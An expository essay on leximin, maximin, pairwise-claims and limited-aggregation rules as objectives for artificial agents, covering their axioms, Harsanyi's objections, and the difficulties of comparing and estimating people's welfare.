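# Leximin, pairwise claims and other non-aggregative decision rules as objectives for artificial agents

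## What it means for a decision rule not to add people up

A decision rule specifies which option an agent should take, given what each option would do to the people it affects. The most common kind in economics and engineering assigns a number to each person's gain or loss, sums the numbers and selects the option with the largest total. Philosophers call this aggregation. Because every small gain adds to the total, enough small gains to many people will outweigh a terrible loss to one, and many philosophers reject that consequence.

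A case from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1998) illustrates the objection to adding people up. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, with equipment lying on his arm. His hand is mashed and he is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match that has an hour left. Scanlon thought they should free him at once, however many millions are watching. Under a rule that sums the viewers' annoyance, a large enough audience would require leaving Jones there until the match ends. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, quotes the case in support of a "non-aggregation principle", on which a great gain to one badly off person takes priority over tiny losses to many.

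Researchers often start with sums or averages when they specify what an advanced AI might pursue. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers one AI that maximizes total human welfare and another that maximizes average welfare, two goals that rank outcomes identically when the population is fixed. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of fitting a language model to people's ratings, largely sidesteps the question of how to reconcile people who disagree. It proposes a system that still maximizes total welfare, but with limits on the harm to any individual or group. Rules that depart further from addition come mostly from moral philosophy and social choice theory, the branch of economics that studies how to turn individual welfare or preferences into a collective decision.

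### Welfare vectors, rankings and choices

All these rules start from a welfare vector, which lists each person's welfare level under an option. If an option leaves three people at levels 3, 7 and 9, its welfare vector is (3, 7, 9). This assumes that welfare can be expressed in numbers and that one person's 3 means the same as another's. The vector also omits everything about an option except welfare levels. In *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne assume for the sake of argument that nothing else matters. But they would reject this as a full account of morality, because it implies that forcing someone to go jogging is no worse than persuading her to, so long as she benefits equally.

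A rule can then take one of two forms. A ranking compares options in pairs and rates one at least as good as the other, regardless of what else is available. A choice function takes the whole set of available options and returns those the agent may choose. Any complete and consistent ranking yields a choice function, since the agent can choose whatever ranks highest. But some choice functions match no single ranking, such as one that selects x when only x and y are available and y when z is available too.

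Larry Temkin's version of the view that small harms cannot add up to a large one is about which outcomes are better, as Tomlin (2017) points out in *On limited aggregation*, whereas Scanlon, Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve ask whom one ought to save. The difference between ranking outcomes and choosing what to do matters in practice for artificial agents. An agent that scores each option separately is ranking them, so it cannot implement a choice function in which the choice between two options depends on whether a third is available.

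### One number to maximize

Standard artificial agents do score options separately. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the usual format in reinforcement learning, in which a reward function assigns a number to each experience and the agent's goal is to maximize the expected sum of these numbers over time, with later rewards discounted. This format has known limits even for an agent that affects nobody. Abel and Ho review a proof that, if the reward may depend only on the latest state, some ways of sorting an agent's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones have no matching reward function.

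The theoretical support for a single number comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences among gambles obey four axioms behaves as though it maximized the expected value of one quantity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) attributes the fact that one quantity is enough to the continuity axiom. Under this axiom, if an agent prefers p to q and q to r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. If p is an ordinary day, q is a day with a headache and r is death, the agent must be willing to accept some small chance of death to avoid the headache. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without this axiom the agent needs a list of numbers in order of priority, where a later number matters only if all the earlier ones tie.

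Scalarization, which means turning a vector into one number, is easy to confuse with adding people up. A welfare vector can be scalarized by taking its lowest entry instead of its sum. An agent that maximizes the expected welfare of whoever ends up worst off fits the standard format, and it adds over time and over possible outcomes without adding over people.

Some non-aggregative rules, including leximin, cannot be represented by a single numerical score. Leximin compares the worst-off people first, then the second worst-off if those are tied, and so on. For two people and any real number x, it ranks the welfare levels (x, x + 2) above (x, x + 1), and ranks both below the corresponding pair for any larger x. A score that preserved this order would need a separate, non-overlapping gap on the number line for each x. Every gap contains a fraction, and there are more real numbers than fractions,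 so no such score exists.

### The exchange-rate test

If the form of the score does not settle whether a rule aggregates, the usual test is whether enough small gains to other people can outweigh a large loss to one person. A rule aggregates if, for any large loss and any small gain, there is some number of people receiving the gain at which the rule favours them over the person facing the loss. Such a rule has a finite exchange rate between losses and gains. A rule does not aggregate, by this test, if there is some large loss and some small gain for which no number of people is enough.

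Fleurbaey and colleagues give two vectors, (3, 8, …, 8) and (1, 9, …, 9). In the first, one person has 3 and everyone else has 8. In the second, that person falls to 1 and everyone else rises to 9. With m others, the totals are 3 + 8m and 1 + 9m, so the second vector has the larger sum when m is at least three.

Giving extra weight to the badly off postpones this without preventing it. Suppose the rule adds up f(w), where w is a person's welfare and f rises ever more slowly, so that a unit matters more to someone who has little. The many win once m exceeds

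(f(3) − f(1)) / (f(9) − f(8)),

which is a finite number for any f that keeps rising. With square roots it takes 5 people; with f(w) = −1/w, a much steeper priority, it takes 49. This family of rules, prioritarianism, is popular as a compromise between utilitarianism and absolute priority for the worst off, and it passes the exchange-rate test just as the plain sum does.

A decision rule can contain a sum and still not be aggregative. The geometric Gini rule, which Fleurbaey and colleagues discuss, orders people from best off to worst off, multiplies their welfare levels by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds the results. The worst-off person's weight always exceeds everyone else's combined, so a loss to her can't be outweighed by gains to others that are each no larger than her loss, however many people gain. This requires weights that grow with the population, and the drawback is that duplicating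 every person can reverse the ranking. The rule ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5), by 16 to 15, but ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66.

A rule that doesn't add people's welfare together can still take account of how many people are affected. Suppose a lifeboat can reach either one swimmer or five others before they drown, and score death as 0 and survival as 100. In ascending order, saving the five gives (0, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100), and saving the one gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 100). Somebody dies either way, so the lowest entries tie, and a rule that considers only the worst off is indifferent. Leximin then compares the second-lowest entries, 100 and 0, and favors saving the five. The number of people determines the choice here, but only among people who have the same amount to lose, and no smaller harms are counted toward it.

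### Four families of rule and one example

*Maximin* selects the option in which the worst-off person fares best, and *leximin* adds the tie-breaks just described. Economists usually justify leximin by deriving it from axioms about fairness and efficiency. Both rules give the worst off absolute priority, so even a tiny benefit to the worst-off person outranks a large benefit to anyone better off.

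Under *pairwise claims* rules, each person has a claim on the agent's help, which is stronger the more she stands to gain and the worse off she is. The agent satisfies the strongest single claim, going to the next strongest if there is a tie. Fleurbaey and colleagues attribute the model to Scanlon and Thomas Nagel, and illustrate it by measuring each person's claim as the difference between the square roots of her two possible outcomes. If the choice is between (1, 25) and (4, 9), the better-off person's claim is 5 − 3 = 2 and the worse-off person's is 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent chooses (1, 25), whereas under leximin it would choose (4, 9).

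*Limited aggregation* lets weaker claims add up against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) offers a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims (ARC), which discards claims that fall too far below the strongest competing claim and sums the rest.

A *lexicographic threshold* sets a level of one objective, such as safety, that the agent must secure before any other objective counts. It ranks objectives rather than people, so whether it adds people up depends on how it measures each objective.

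Tomlin uses a pair of cases that distinguishes most of these rules. In the first, an agent can either save one person from death or cure some number of others of a mild headache. In the second, the alternative is to save some number of others from paralysis. To apply the rules, we stipulate that full health is 100, a mild headache 99, paralysis 40 and death 0, and that five people face paralysis. For ARC, we also stipulate that a claim's strength is the size of the gain, and that a claim counts if it is at least half as strong as the strongest competing claim.

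| Rule | One death or many headaches | One death or five paralyses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Cures the headaches once there are 101 | Saves the five |
| Sum of square roots | Cures the headaches once there are 200 | Saves the five |
| Maximin, leximin | Saves the one, whatever the number | Saves the one |
| Pairwise claims | Saves the one, whatever the number | Saves the one |
| ARC | Saves the one, whatever the number | Saves the five |
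| Threshold: first, fewest people below 20 | Saves the one, whatever the number | Saves the one |
| Threshold: first, fewest people below 50 | Saves the one, whatever the number | Saves the five |

Tomlin and Voorhoeve both report that many people want a rule on which no number of headaches outweighs a life but some number of paralyses does. ARC meets both conditions. The sum fails the first, because enough headaches would outweigh a life, and leximin fails the second, because it would let a million people become paralysed to save one from death.

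The rule in the last row of the table achieves the same combination more crudely, and it shows how easily a rule can end up adding people up again. It counts the people below 50, so it treats death and paralysis as equally bad, and two paralyses outweigh one death. Worse, the agent would let one person die to lift two others across that line, however small their gains, for example from 49 to 51. The plain sum would give up a life for gains of 2 units only if at least 51 people received them.

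### Summing people, summing chances and summing opinions

Machines combine many things besides people's welfare, and the literature calls all of this "aggregation". *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. *Value aggregation* combines the morally relevant features of an option into an overall evaluation. *Uncertainty aggregation* combines evaluations across possible states of the world and across moral theories that might be correct, typically as a probability-weighted sum. *Social aggregation* combines different people's preferences or judgments about what the machine should do, as a vote does.

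An agent with one dose of a drug has to decide how a death compares with many headaches, how to account for a 30 per cent chance that the drug fails, and how to settle a disagreement among the hospital's staff about which patients come first. Summing welfare across people belongs to the first of these tasks. Baum and Slavkovik's scheme classes it as value aggregation, along with trade-offs between unlike goods such as privacy and historical truth. They use "social" for combining people's opinions, not their gains and losses. Maximin, leximin and the claims-based rules are alternatives to summing in the interpersonal part of value aggregation.

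They also begin with a broader sense of "aggregation" than the philosophers use. In this mathematical sense, an aggregation function is anything that turns a list of values into one summary value, so the minimum qualifies along with the sum. Their formal definition of value aggregation is narrower and happens to exclude the minimum, because it requires that adding a morally positive entry to the list always raise the overall value, and adding an entry never raises the minimum. A designer who adopted that definition as neutral would therefore rule out maximin without considering any argument about it.

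Keeping the three apart also matters because, as Baum and Slavkovik argue, a designer who asks people what they want still makes a moral choice in deciding whom to ask and how to combine the answers. People voting in a perfectly fair election might choose a machine that maximizes total welfare, while a single programmer with no mandate from anyone might give it leximin.

### Two questions about running such a rule

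Failing the exchange-rate test on paper is one thing, and two doubts arise once an agent has to act on the rule.

A rule that doesn't add people up may be implemented in a way that does. For instance, an engineer might approximate leximin with a weighted sum because the learning algorithm needs a single score. If welfare comes in whole levels and each level is a thousand times as urgent as the next one up, the sum gives the same verdicts as leximin as long as fewer than a thousand people are involved. With a few thousand people, small gains to more than a thousand people at level 1 can outweigh rescuing one person at level 0, even though the code hasn't changed. Expected values, repeated decisions and noisy estimates of welfare might also reintroduce a finite exchange rate between gains to the worse off and gains to the better off.

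The other doubt is whether the rule drives a capable optimizer to extremes. Fleurbaey and colleagues construct a sequence of 100 decisions for a population in which 100 people have nothing and 400 have 200 units each. Each decision gives 3 units to a different poor person and takes 1 unit from every rich person, which someone with Scanlon's sympathies could easily accept. By the end, the poor have 3 units each, the rich have 100 each, and total welfare has fallen from 80,000 to 40,300. An agent that makes such choices quickly and without pause would reach this outcome without ever breaking its rule.

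The rule is also hard to soften. In *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) prove that anyone who accepts two conditions must accept maximin. The first is that tiny gains to well-off people, however many, cannot justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst off. The second is that copying the whole population should leave a verdict unchanged. Maximin gives full priority to the worst-off person, even when her gain is tiny and any number of others lose substantially.

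## Maximin and leximin: definitions, axioms and the price of absolute priority

Maximin and leximin compare options by welfare position, starting from the worst off, and ignore who occupies each position. Let u(1), ..., u(n) be the entries of a welfare vector u for n people in ascending order, so that u(1) is the lowest level and u(n) the highest. *A characterization of maximin* (Bosmans and Ooghe, 2013) defines the two orders as follows.

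- **Maximin:** u is at least as good as v if and only if u(1) ≥ v(1).
- **Leximin:** u is at least as good as v if and only if the sorted vectors are identical, or u(j) > v(j) at the first position j where they differ.

Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, illustrate leximin with the vectors (5, 2, 4), (2, 6, 3) and (8, 7, 1). Sorted from lowest to highest, these become (2, 4, 5), (2, 3, 6) and (1, 7, 8). Maximin rules out the third and is indifferent between the first two, while leximin selects the first because its second-lowest value is 4 rather than 3. Without sorting, an ordinary lexicographic comparison would start with whoever is listed first and select (8, 7, 1).

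Maximin's indifference can be wasteful. It ranks (0, 0, 0) and (0, 100, 100) as equally good, so a maximin agent may discard a benefit to two people because a third gets nothing either way. If one person stays at the same lowest level whatever the agent does, every option ties and the rule gives no guidance. Maximin satisfies only *weak Pareto*, which requires that an option be better if everyone gains. *Strong Pareto* requires that it be better if someone gains and nobody loses. Leximin satisfies this too, because raising one entry and lowering none cannot lower any sorted position, so the first position to change must rise.

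Maximin and leximin come from the debate about the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle, set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), allows inequalities only if they benefit the least well off. *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) credits the economist Amartya Sen with defining leximin in 1970, in relation to Rawls's work. Rawls also gave a version with the same tie-breaks, but Shenoy and Martin describe it as ranking "representative" members of social groups rather than individuals.

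### Three axioms that leave only leximin

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond proved that leximin is the only ranking that satisfies three axioms. Each axiom is easiest to understand in a two-person example.

*Anonymity* makes (3, 8) and (8, 3) equally good, because it doesn't matter who has which level. *Strong Pareto* makes (3, 9) better than (3, 8). *Hammond equity* applies when two people's interests conflict, everyone else is unaffected, and the same person is the worse off of the two under both options. The option that is better for that person is then at least as good as the other, so (4, 5) is at least as good as (3, 100). In symbols, if v_i < u_i < u_j < v_j and everyone else has the same level in u and v, then u is at least as good as v.

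The plain sum and the sum of square roots both satisfy anonymity and strong Pareto, so Hammond equity must be what excludes them. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity* (2026) states it alongside the much weaker Pigou–Dalton principle. Pigou–Dalton supports a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person only if the total stays the same, as in moving from (3, 100) to (4, 99). Hammond equity drops this condition, so it also supports taking 95 units from the better-off person to give the worse-off person one. According to *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026), Hammond developed the axiom by generalizing and strengthening a "Weak Equity Axiom" that Sen had suggested in 1973.

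An axiom about two people may seem too narrow to settle a conflict between one person and a crowd. It does so by repetition. Start from (1, 9, 9, 9) and make four changes:

(1, 9, 9, 9) → (1.2, 3, 9, 9) → (1.4, 3, 3, 9) → (1.6, 3, 3, 3) → (2, 3, 3, 3)

In each of the first three steps, the worst-off person gains 0.2 and one other person loses 6, so by Hammond equity the result is at least as good as what came before. The last step harms nobody and is an improvement by strong Pareto. If "at least as good as" is transitive, (2, 3, 3, 3) is better than (1, 9, 9, 9). The same argument works with a million people at 9, but the worst-off person's gain has to be divided into about a million parts.

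The rest of the proof covers the other cases. Anonymity lets us sort both vectors before comparing them. If the lowest levels tie, the same chain works for the second-lowest person, because Hammond equity requires only that the beneficiary be the worse off of the two people in conflict, not the worst off of all. If every position ties, anonymity makes the options equally good, which completes the derivation of leximin. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond, 1979) generalized this result by showing that, under fairly standard conditions, treating two-person conflicts equitably, in whatever sense, commits one to treating all conflicts equitably in that sense.

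However, the slices have to exist. If welfare comes only in whole units, there is no level between 1 and 2 to pass through, and a sum can satisfy all three axioms. Suppose the agent maximises the sum of −1/2^w, where w is each person's welfare. Raising someone from w to w + 1 always adds more to the sum than any single better-off person's loss can subtract while that person stays above her, so the worse-off person wins every two-person conflict. But moving from (1, 9, 9, 9) to (2, 3, 3, 3) adds 0.25 for the worst off and subtracts about 0.37 for the other three, so the agent rejects the move. An engineer who tested this agent only on two-person conflicts could not distinguish it from a leximin agent.

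Hammond equity gives priority to the worse off in each conflict, which isn't quite the same as favouring equality. Bosmans and Ooghe compare (11, 11, 1000, 1000) with (10, 100, 1000, 1000). The axiom favours the first, although the Gini coefficient and several other standard measures count it as more unequal because the gap between the second person and the top is wider. d'Aspremont and Gevers state the theorem with a slightly stricter form of the axiom and refer readers to Hammond for the proof. They describe leximin as making a dictator of the lowest rank that isn't indifferent. The dictator is a position, and different people may hold it under different options.

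### Numbers count only in exact ties

If death counts as 0 and survival as 10, saving the five in the earlier lifeboat case gives (0, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10), and saving the one gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10). Leximin favors saving the five, but only because the lowest entries are exactly equal.

Suppose that the five, if the agent abandons them, would end up at 0.01 instead of 0, perhaps because they would live a few hours longer. Saving the one now gives (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 10), whose lowest entry is higher than 0, so leximin favours saving the one. The same happens at any positive level, however small, and leximin favours saving the five only at exactly 0. Leximin therefore violates *continuity*, the requirement that a ranking that holds throughout a sequence of vectors also hold at the limit. Its attractive verdict that the agent should save the larger number depends on a tie that real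 measurements of welfare would almost never produce.

Bosmans and Ooghe show that maximin is the only ranking that satisfies anonymity, continuity, weak Pareto and Hammond equity. Together with Hammond's theorem, this means that anyone who accepts anonymity and Hammond equity has to choose between strong Pareto and continuity. Maximin avoids leximin's jumps but wastes benefits that leximin would count.

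Despite the jumps, Abernethy and colleagues prove that a leximin-best vector exists whenever the set of achievable vectors is non-empty, closed and bounded. But the jumps make it harder to find reliably. The usual procedure maximizes the lowest level, then maximizes the second lowest while keeping the lowest at its maximum, and so on. Abernethy and colleagues show that for some sets of options, an arbitrarily small error in these steps can leave the final answer far from the leximin optimum. This can't happen if the set is a convex polytope, a region with flat sides.

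A leximin agent also has no score to maximize when welfare can take any real value. As argued earlier, such a score would need a separate gap on the number line for every real number, which is impossible. The economist Gérard Debreu gave this argument for lexicographic orders. It doesn't assume that the score is continuous, so it rules out discontinuous scores too. A designer can still have the agent sort and compare welfare vectors directly or, if welfare takes only finitely many levels, construct a score that works for a fixed population.

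### Harsanyi's objection

Choosing (2, 3, 3, 3) over (1, 9, 9, 9) lowers total welfare from 28 to 11, because one person gains 1 unit and three others lose 6 each. Maximin and leximin would make the same choice even if the gain were a thousandth of a unit and a billion people lost, provided they all stayed above the person who gains.

The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi made this the centre of his attack on Rawls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), where he offered several cases. In one, a society has indivisible surplus resources that can fund either advanced teaching for someone with an exceptional gift and passion for mathematics, or training that would help a person with a severe intellectual disability in some trivial way, such as learning to tie his shoelaces. If the training leads to (11, 60) and the teaching to (10, 90), with the disabled person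 listed first, both maximin and leximin require the training. In another case, a treatment is extremely expensive, improves the disabled person's condition only slightly, and forces society to deny higher education to others. Harsanyi wrote that the difference principle would require the treatment however many people lost their education and however much they wanted it.

Harsanyi's best-known medical case is weaker. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi says the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient because he is less fortunate. But whoever goes without the drug dies. If we score each patient by his remaining years, treating the healthy one gives something like (40, 0) and treating the other gives (0, 0.5). Maximin ranks the two outcomes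 equally, and leximin favors treating the healthy patient. The verdict Harsanyi describes follows only if the cancer patient would be worse off than the other even if the other died, for instance because we count whole lives and his has been much harder.

The economist Kenneth Arrow had already raised the same problem for a whole society. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), he imagined medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, at a cost that reduces everyone else to poverty. Maximin would apparently require them. The patients are a resource sink because, however much society spends on them, they never become well enough off for anyone else to take priority.

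### Replies from Rawls and from the separateness of persons

Rawls first replied that such conflicts would not arise in practice. He assumed that societies are "close-knit", so that improving the prospects of the better off continually improves those of the worst off as well. Arrow thought this plainly false, since a government can cut welfare payments and taxes on high incomes at the same time. He added that if it were true, maximin and the sum would recommend the same policies, so the choice between them would make no practical difference.

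A better reply limits where the principle applies. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that his criterion of fair distribution is separate from the maximin rule for choices under uncertainty. This answers another of Harsanyi's cases, in which a person refuses an excellent job in Chicago because the plane might crash. In the same paper, Rawls called maximin "a macro not a micro principle", meant for designing institutions and not for deciding how a doctor treats patients. Edgren (1995), in *On the relevance of John Rawls's theory of justice to welfare economics*, likewise objects that economists misuse Rawls when they turn the difference principle into a general test for allocating resources.

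Harsanyi answered that his cases have nothing to do with scale. He pointed out that a whole country must decide whether its health service should favour the patients who would benefit most or those who are most hopelessly ill. He also asked what number of people could mark the point at which moral principles change. Rawls's distinction is between institutions and single allocations, so the question about numbers misses it. The health service example is harder to dismiss, because the rules for allocating care are themselves an institution. Either way, Rawls's distinction gives little help to a designer who wants leximin to govern an agent's individual actions, because Rawls rejected that use.

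Defenders of leximin as a general rule appeal instead to the separateness of persons. Nobody experiences the combined loss of the three people who fall from 9 to 3. Each loses 6 and still ends up better off than the fourth person, so none can say that the agent left her worst off. Rawls similarly wrote that each person has "an inviolability founded on justice", and he linked the difference principle to Kant's demand that we treat people as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi found this link forced. He argued that denying someone resources he has no prior right to doesn't use him as a means, and that if it did, sacrificing another person's urgent need to his trivial one would be worse.

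The appeal to separate persons supports a refusal to sum, but it doesn't by itself support leximin. Each of the three can object that she would lose 6 so that someone else can gain 1, and a rule that compares individual gains and losses may favor her without adding anyone else's loss to hers. Justifying leximin requires the further premise that how badly off a person is always matters more than how much she stands to gain or lose. Hammond equity is the two-person version of this premise.

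Rawls also argued from reciprocity. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, notes that Rawls's late defence of the difference principle starts from an equal division of income and wealth. Relative to that baseline, people who end up with more can reasonably be asked to accept arrangements that also benefit those with less. This argument has some force when people are poor because of how a society divides its income, but less when they are badly off because of an illness that no division of income caused, as in the cases Harsanyi and Arrow had in mind.

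Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals and that neither made a technical mistake in decision theory. That seems right about their premises, but someone who shares Rawls's ideals still has to decide whether to accept the resource sink.

### Why more power makes the problem worse

Harsanyi conceded that Rawls's theory and utilitarianism have much the same practical implications in most situations, and that maximin is a useful approximation in the study of income tax. This agreement depends partly on ignorance and limited technology, which restrict how much the worst off can benefit from extra resources. Once a teacher has taught the disabled person everything he can learn, further spending does nothing for him, and leximin allows the remaining money to go to the mathematician.

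A more capable optimizer raises that ceiling. Suppose that giving the worst-off person r units brings her to 1 + r/(1 + r), which approaches 2 but never reaches it, and that everyone else has 2 plus an equal share of whatever is left. Leximin then gives her every unit, however many there are. She reaches 1.99 with 99 units and 1.999 with 999, so the extra 900 units raise her level by only 0.009 and leave everyone else at 2.

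Larger resources don't always have this effect. If the agent could bring her up to 2, she would draw level with the others, and under leximin the agent would then share out the rest. With ample resources, absolute priority would then take little from the others, since the agent could cure the worst off and still have plenty left. The danger comes from conditions that the agent can always improve slightly but never cure, and an agent responsible for millions of people is more likely than a doctor with two patients to have someone in such a condition under its care.

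A more capable agent also has more options to choose from. A government choosing among a handful of tax schemes may never encounter one that gives the poorest citizen an extra penny and ruins everybody else. An optimizer searching billions of plans for the one with the highest minimum may well find such a plan, and under leximin the damage to everyone else would count against it only if another plan left the poorest citizen exactly as well off.

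## Comparing and estimating people's welfare for a leximin agent

To find the plan with the highest minimum welfare, an optimizer must be able to tell who is worst off under each plan. The examples so far gave this information as exact numbers on a common scale. A real agent has to infer it from medical records, incomes, questionnaires or behaviour, and how much it must infer depends on its decision rule.

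Two kinds of comparison between people matter here. A *level comparison* is about who is worse off, such as whether Ana would be worse off under one option than Ben would be under another. A *difference comparison* is about who has more at stake, such as whether Ana would gain more than Ben would lose. Neither can be inferred from the other. For example, a nurse may be sure that a patient in intensive care is worse off than one with a broken wrist without knowing which of them would gain more from an hour of a doctor's time.

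### What each rule must know

Suppose an agent can fund either a clinic, which is better for Ana, or a road, which is better for Ben. Each row of the table uses a different measure of their welfare and lists Ana's level first. In every row, Ana prefers the clinic and Ben prefers the road.

| Measurement | Clinic | Road | Leximin | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | (5, 8) | (3, 12) | Clinic | Road |
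| Ben's figures divided by 4 | (5, 2) | (3, 3) | Road | Clinic |
| Ben's figures reduced by 6 | (5, 2) | (3, 6) | Road | Road |
| Level 3 renumbered as 0 for everyone | (5, 8) | (0, 12) | Clinic | Clinic |

Dividing Ben's figures by 4 reverses the verdicts of both leximin and the sum. Subtracting 6 from his original figures leaves his gain from the road at 4, so the sum still favours the road. But he now appears worse off than Ana under the clinic, so leximin switches to the road. Renumbering level 3 as 0 for everyone preserves the order of the levels, so leximin gives its original verdict. But it raises Ana's gain from the clinic from 2 to 5, which is enough to make the sum favour the clinic.

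d'Aspremont and Gevers, following a suggestion of Sen's, showed that these tolerances come close to defining the two rules. They assume anonymity, strong Pareto and that the ranking of two options depends only on people's welfare under those two. If shifting each person's scale up or down separately must never change the ranking, the sum is the only rule left. Leximin is the only rule left if the ranking must instead survive any order-preserving renumbering that applies to everyone alike, provided that people who are indifferent have no influence and that we exclude leximax, which gives absolute priority to the best off.

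They also prove that, under the same conditions, a rule that compares only welfare levels must favor the worse-off person in every two-person conflict or the better-off person in every one. It can't weigh a tiny gain for one person against a huge loss for the other, because that requires comparing differences in welfare. Harsanyi's complaint that leximin ignores how little the worst off may gain is therefore partly a complaint about the information leximin uses.

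Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, report that if an agent can make neither kind of comparison, no ranking can satisfy both anonymity and weak Pareto. A two-person example shows why. Anonymity makes (1, 2) and (2, 1) equally good. If the agent may renumber each person's levels separately, it knows only that Ana prefers one of these options and Ben the other, so it must treat every such conflict as a tie. Then (1, 2) and (3, 4) both tie with (5, 0), so they must be equally good. This violates weak Pareto, because both people are better off under (3, 4).

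ARC needs to compare both gains and levels of welfare between people, because the strength of a claim in Voorhoeve's sense depends on both. It may also need a meaningful zero. If we measure claims by differences in square roots, as in the earlier example, and the agent chooses between (4, 16) and (0, 25), the worse-off person's claim is 2 and the better-off person's is 1. If we add 100 to every level, the claims become 0.20 and 0.41, so the better-off person now has the stronger claim. The worse-off person's claim is also less than half as strong as the other, so it would no longer count under the relevance threshold we used before. Adding 100 doesn't change the verdict of leximin or the plain sum.

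The sum of square roots has the same weakness. Blackorby and Bossert cite a theorem by Deschamps and Gevers on rankings that use both levels and differences of welfare but no fixed zero. With three or more people, any such ranking that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, independence from people who are indifferent and a very weak equity condition is either leximin or a rule that ranks outcomes by total welfare whenever the totals differ.

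Leximin requires little information about people's welfare, which might be a reason to use it when a designer has little data. d'Aspremont and Gevers rejected this argument because they thought that once we can compare people at all, requiring less information saves nothing. That may be too strong for cases like triage, where staff can order conditions by severity without measuring them. But leximin also makes every choice depend on ordering the worst-off people correctly.

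### Substitutes for a common scale

Designers who lack a common scale usually construct one. A popular method gives each person's worst available outcome a score of 0 and her best a score of 1. This assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If the agent can either end Ana's severe pain or improve Ben's coffee, the normalized scores for Ana and Ben are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the two options tie under leximin.

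Another method scores each person's welfare as a share of the most they could reach. Suppose Ana has an incurable illness and can reach at most 10, while Ben can reach 100. One plan puts them at 9 and 50, another at 6 and 70. The shares are (0.9, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.7), so leximin on shares chooses the second plan, which gives Ana 3 units less than the first and Ben 20 more. The method assumes that someone with poor prospects has less to complain about. Its choice between two plans can also depend on a third option that it rejects. If a new treatment could bring Ana to 20 but would leave Ben at 5, Ana's shares under the original plans would halve to 0.45 and 0.3, and leximin would switch to the first plan while still rejecting the treatment.

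With a resource index, such as income, an agent doesn't have to measure welfare. But a wheelchair user and her neighbour then count as equally well off if they earn the same, even if she spends half of her income on getting around. Sen objected to Rawls's index of "primary goods" on these grounds and proposed comparing capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. A capability index needs weights, though. If Ana scores 2 for mobility and 8 for friendship, and Ben scores 6 and 5, equal weights make Ana the worse off, by 5 to 5.5. Counting friendship double makes Ben the worse off, by 5.3 to 6. The weights combine parts of one person's life and don't add up different people's welfare, but whoever sets them decides whether Ana or Ben gets absolute priority.

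Learning systems often estimate what people want from their choices between pairs of options. The standard model makes the probability that someone picks x over y depend on u(x) − u(y), the difference between her utilities for them. Adding 100 to all of her utilities changes none of the model's predictions, so the system can't learn her level from her choices, however many it collects. An engineer who fitted one such model to each person and ran leximin on the results would compare levels that the fitting procedure had set arbitrarily, as in the third row of the table. Maximizing the sum of utilities avoids this problem, but it can still weigh people wrongly because the model infers large differences in utility when someone chooses consistently. A decisive person with little at stake can therefore look like a hesitant person with a great deal at stake.

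### The lowest of many noisy estimates

Suppose now that the agent has a common scale but measures each person's level with some error. If 1,000 people are equally well off and the errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the average of the estimates will typically be off by about 0.03 standard deviations, and is as likely to be too high as too low. The lowest estimate will be about 3.2 standard deviations too low on average. For n people, the exact expected value of the lowest error is

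−n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) explains how to evaluate such integrals numerically. Chen and Tyler (1999) give a close approximation, −Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n)), which comes to −3.22 for 1,000 people. For errors of any other size, one simply multiplies by their standard deviation, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* points out. The bias is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 people, 2.5 for 100 and 4.9 for a million, so adding people makes the estimated minimum less accurate and the estimated average more so.

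This bias can make a leximin agent lower the minimum it is trying to raise. Suppose all 1,000 people are really at 50, and the agent's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest estimate will be around 34. Suppose the agent can give that person 1 unit by taking 14 from someone whom it correctly estimates to be at 50. The estimated minimum would rise to about 35, so the agent accepts. In reality, the first person rises from 50 to 51 and the second falls from 50 to 36. An agent that maximized the sum would refuse to take 14 units from one person to give 1 to another. Its errors about levels would not matter, because they cancel when it subtracts one option's total from another's.

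Decision analysts call a similar problem the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that an agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even when every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all worth 0 and their estimates have standard normal errors, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, the disappointment is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

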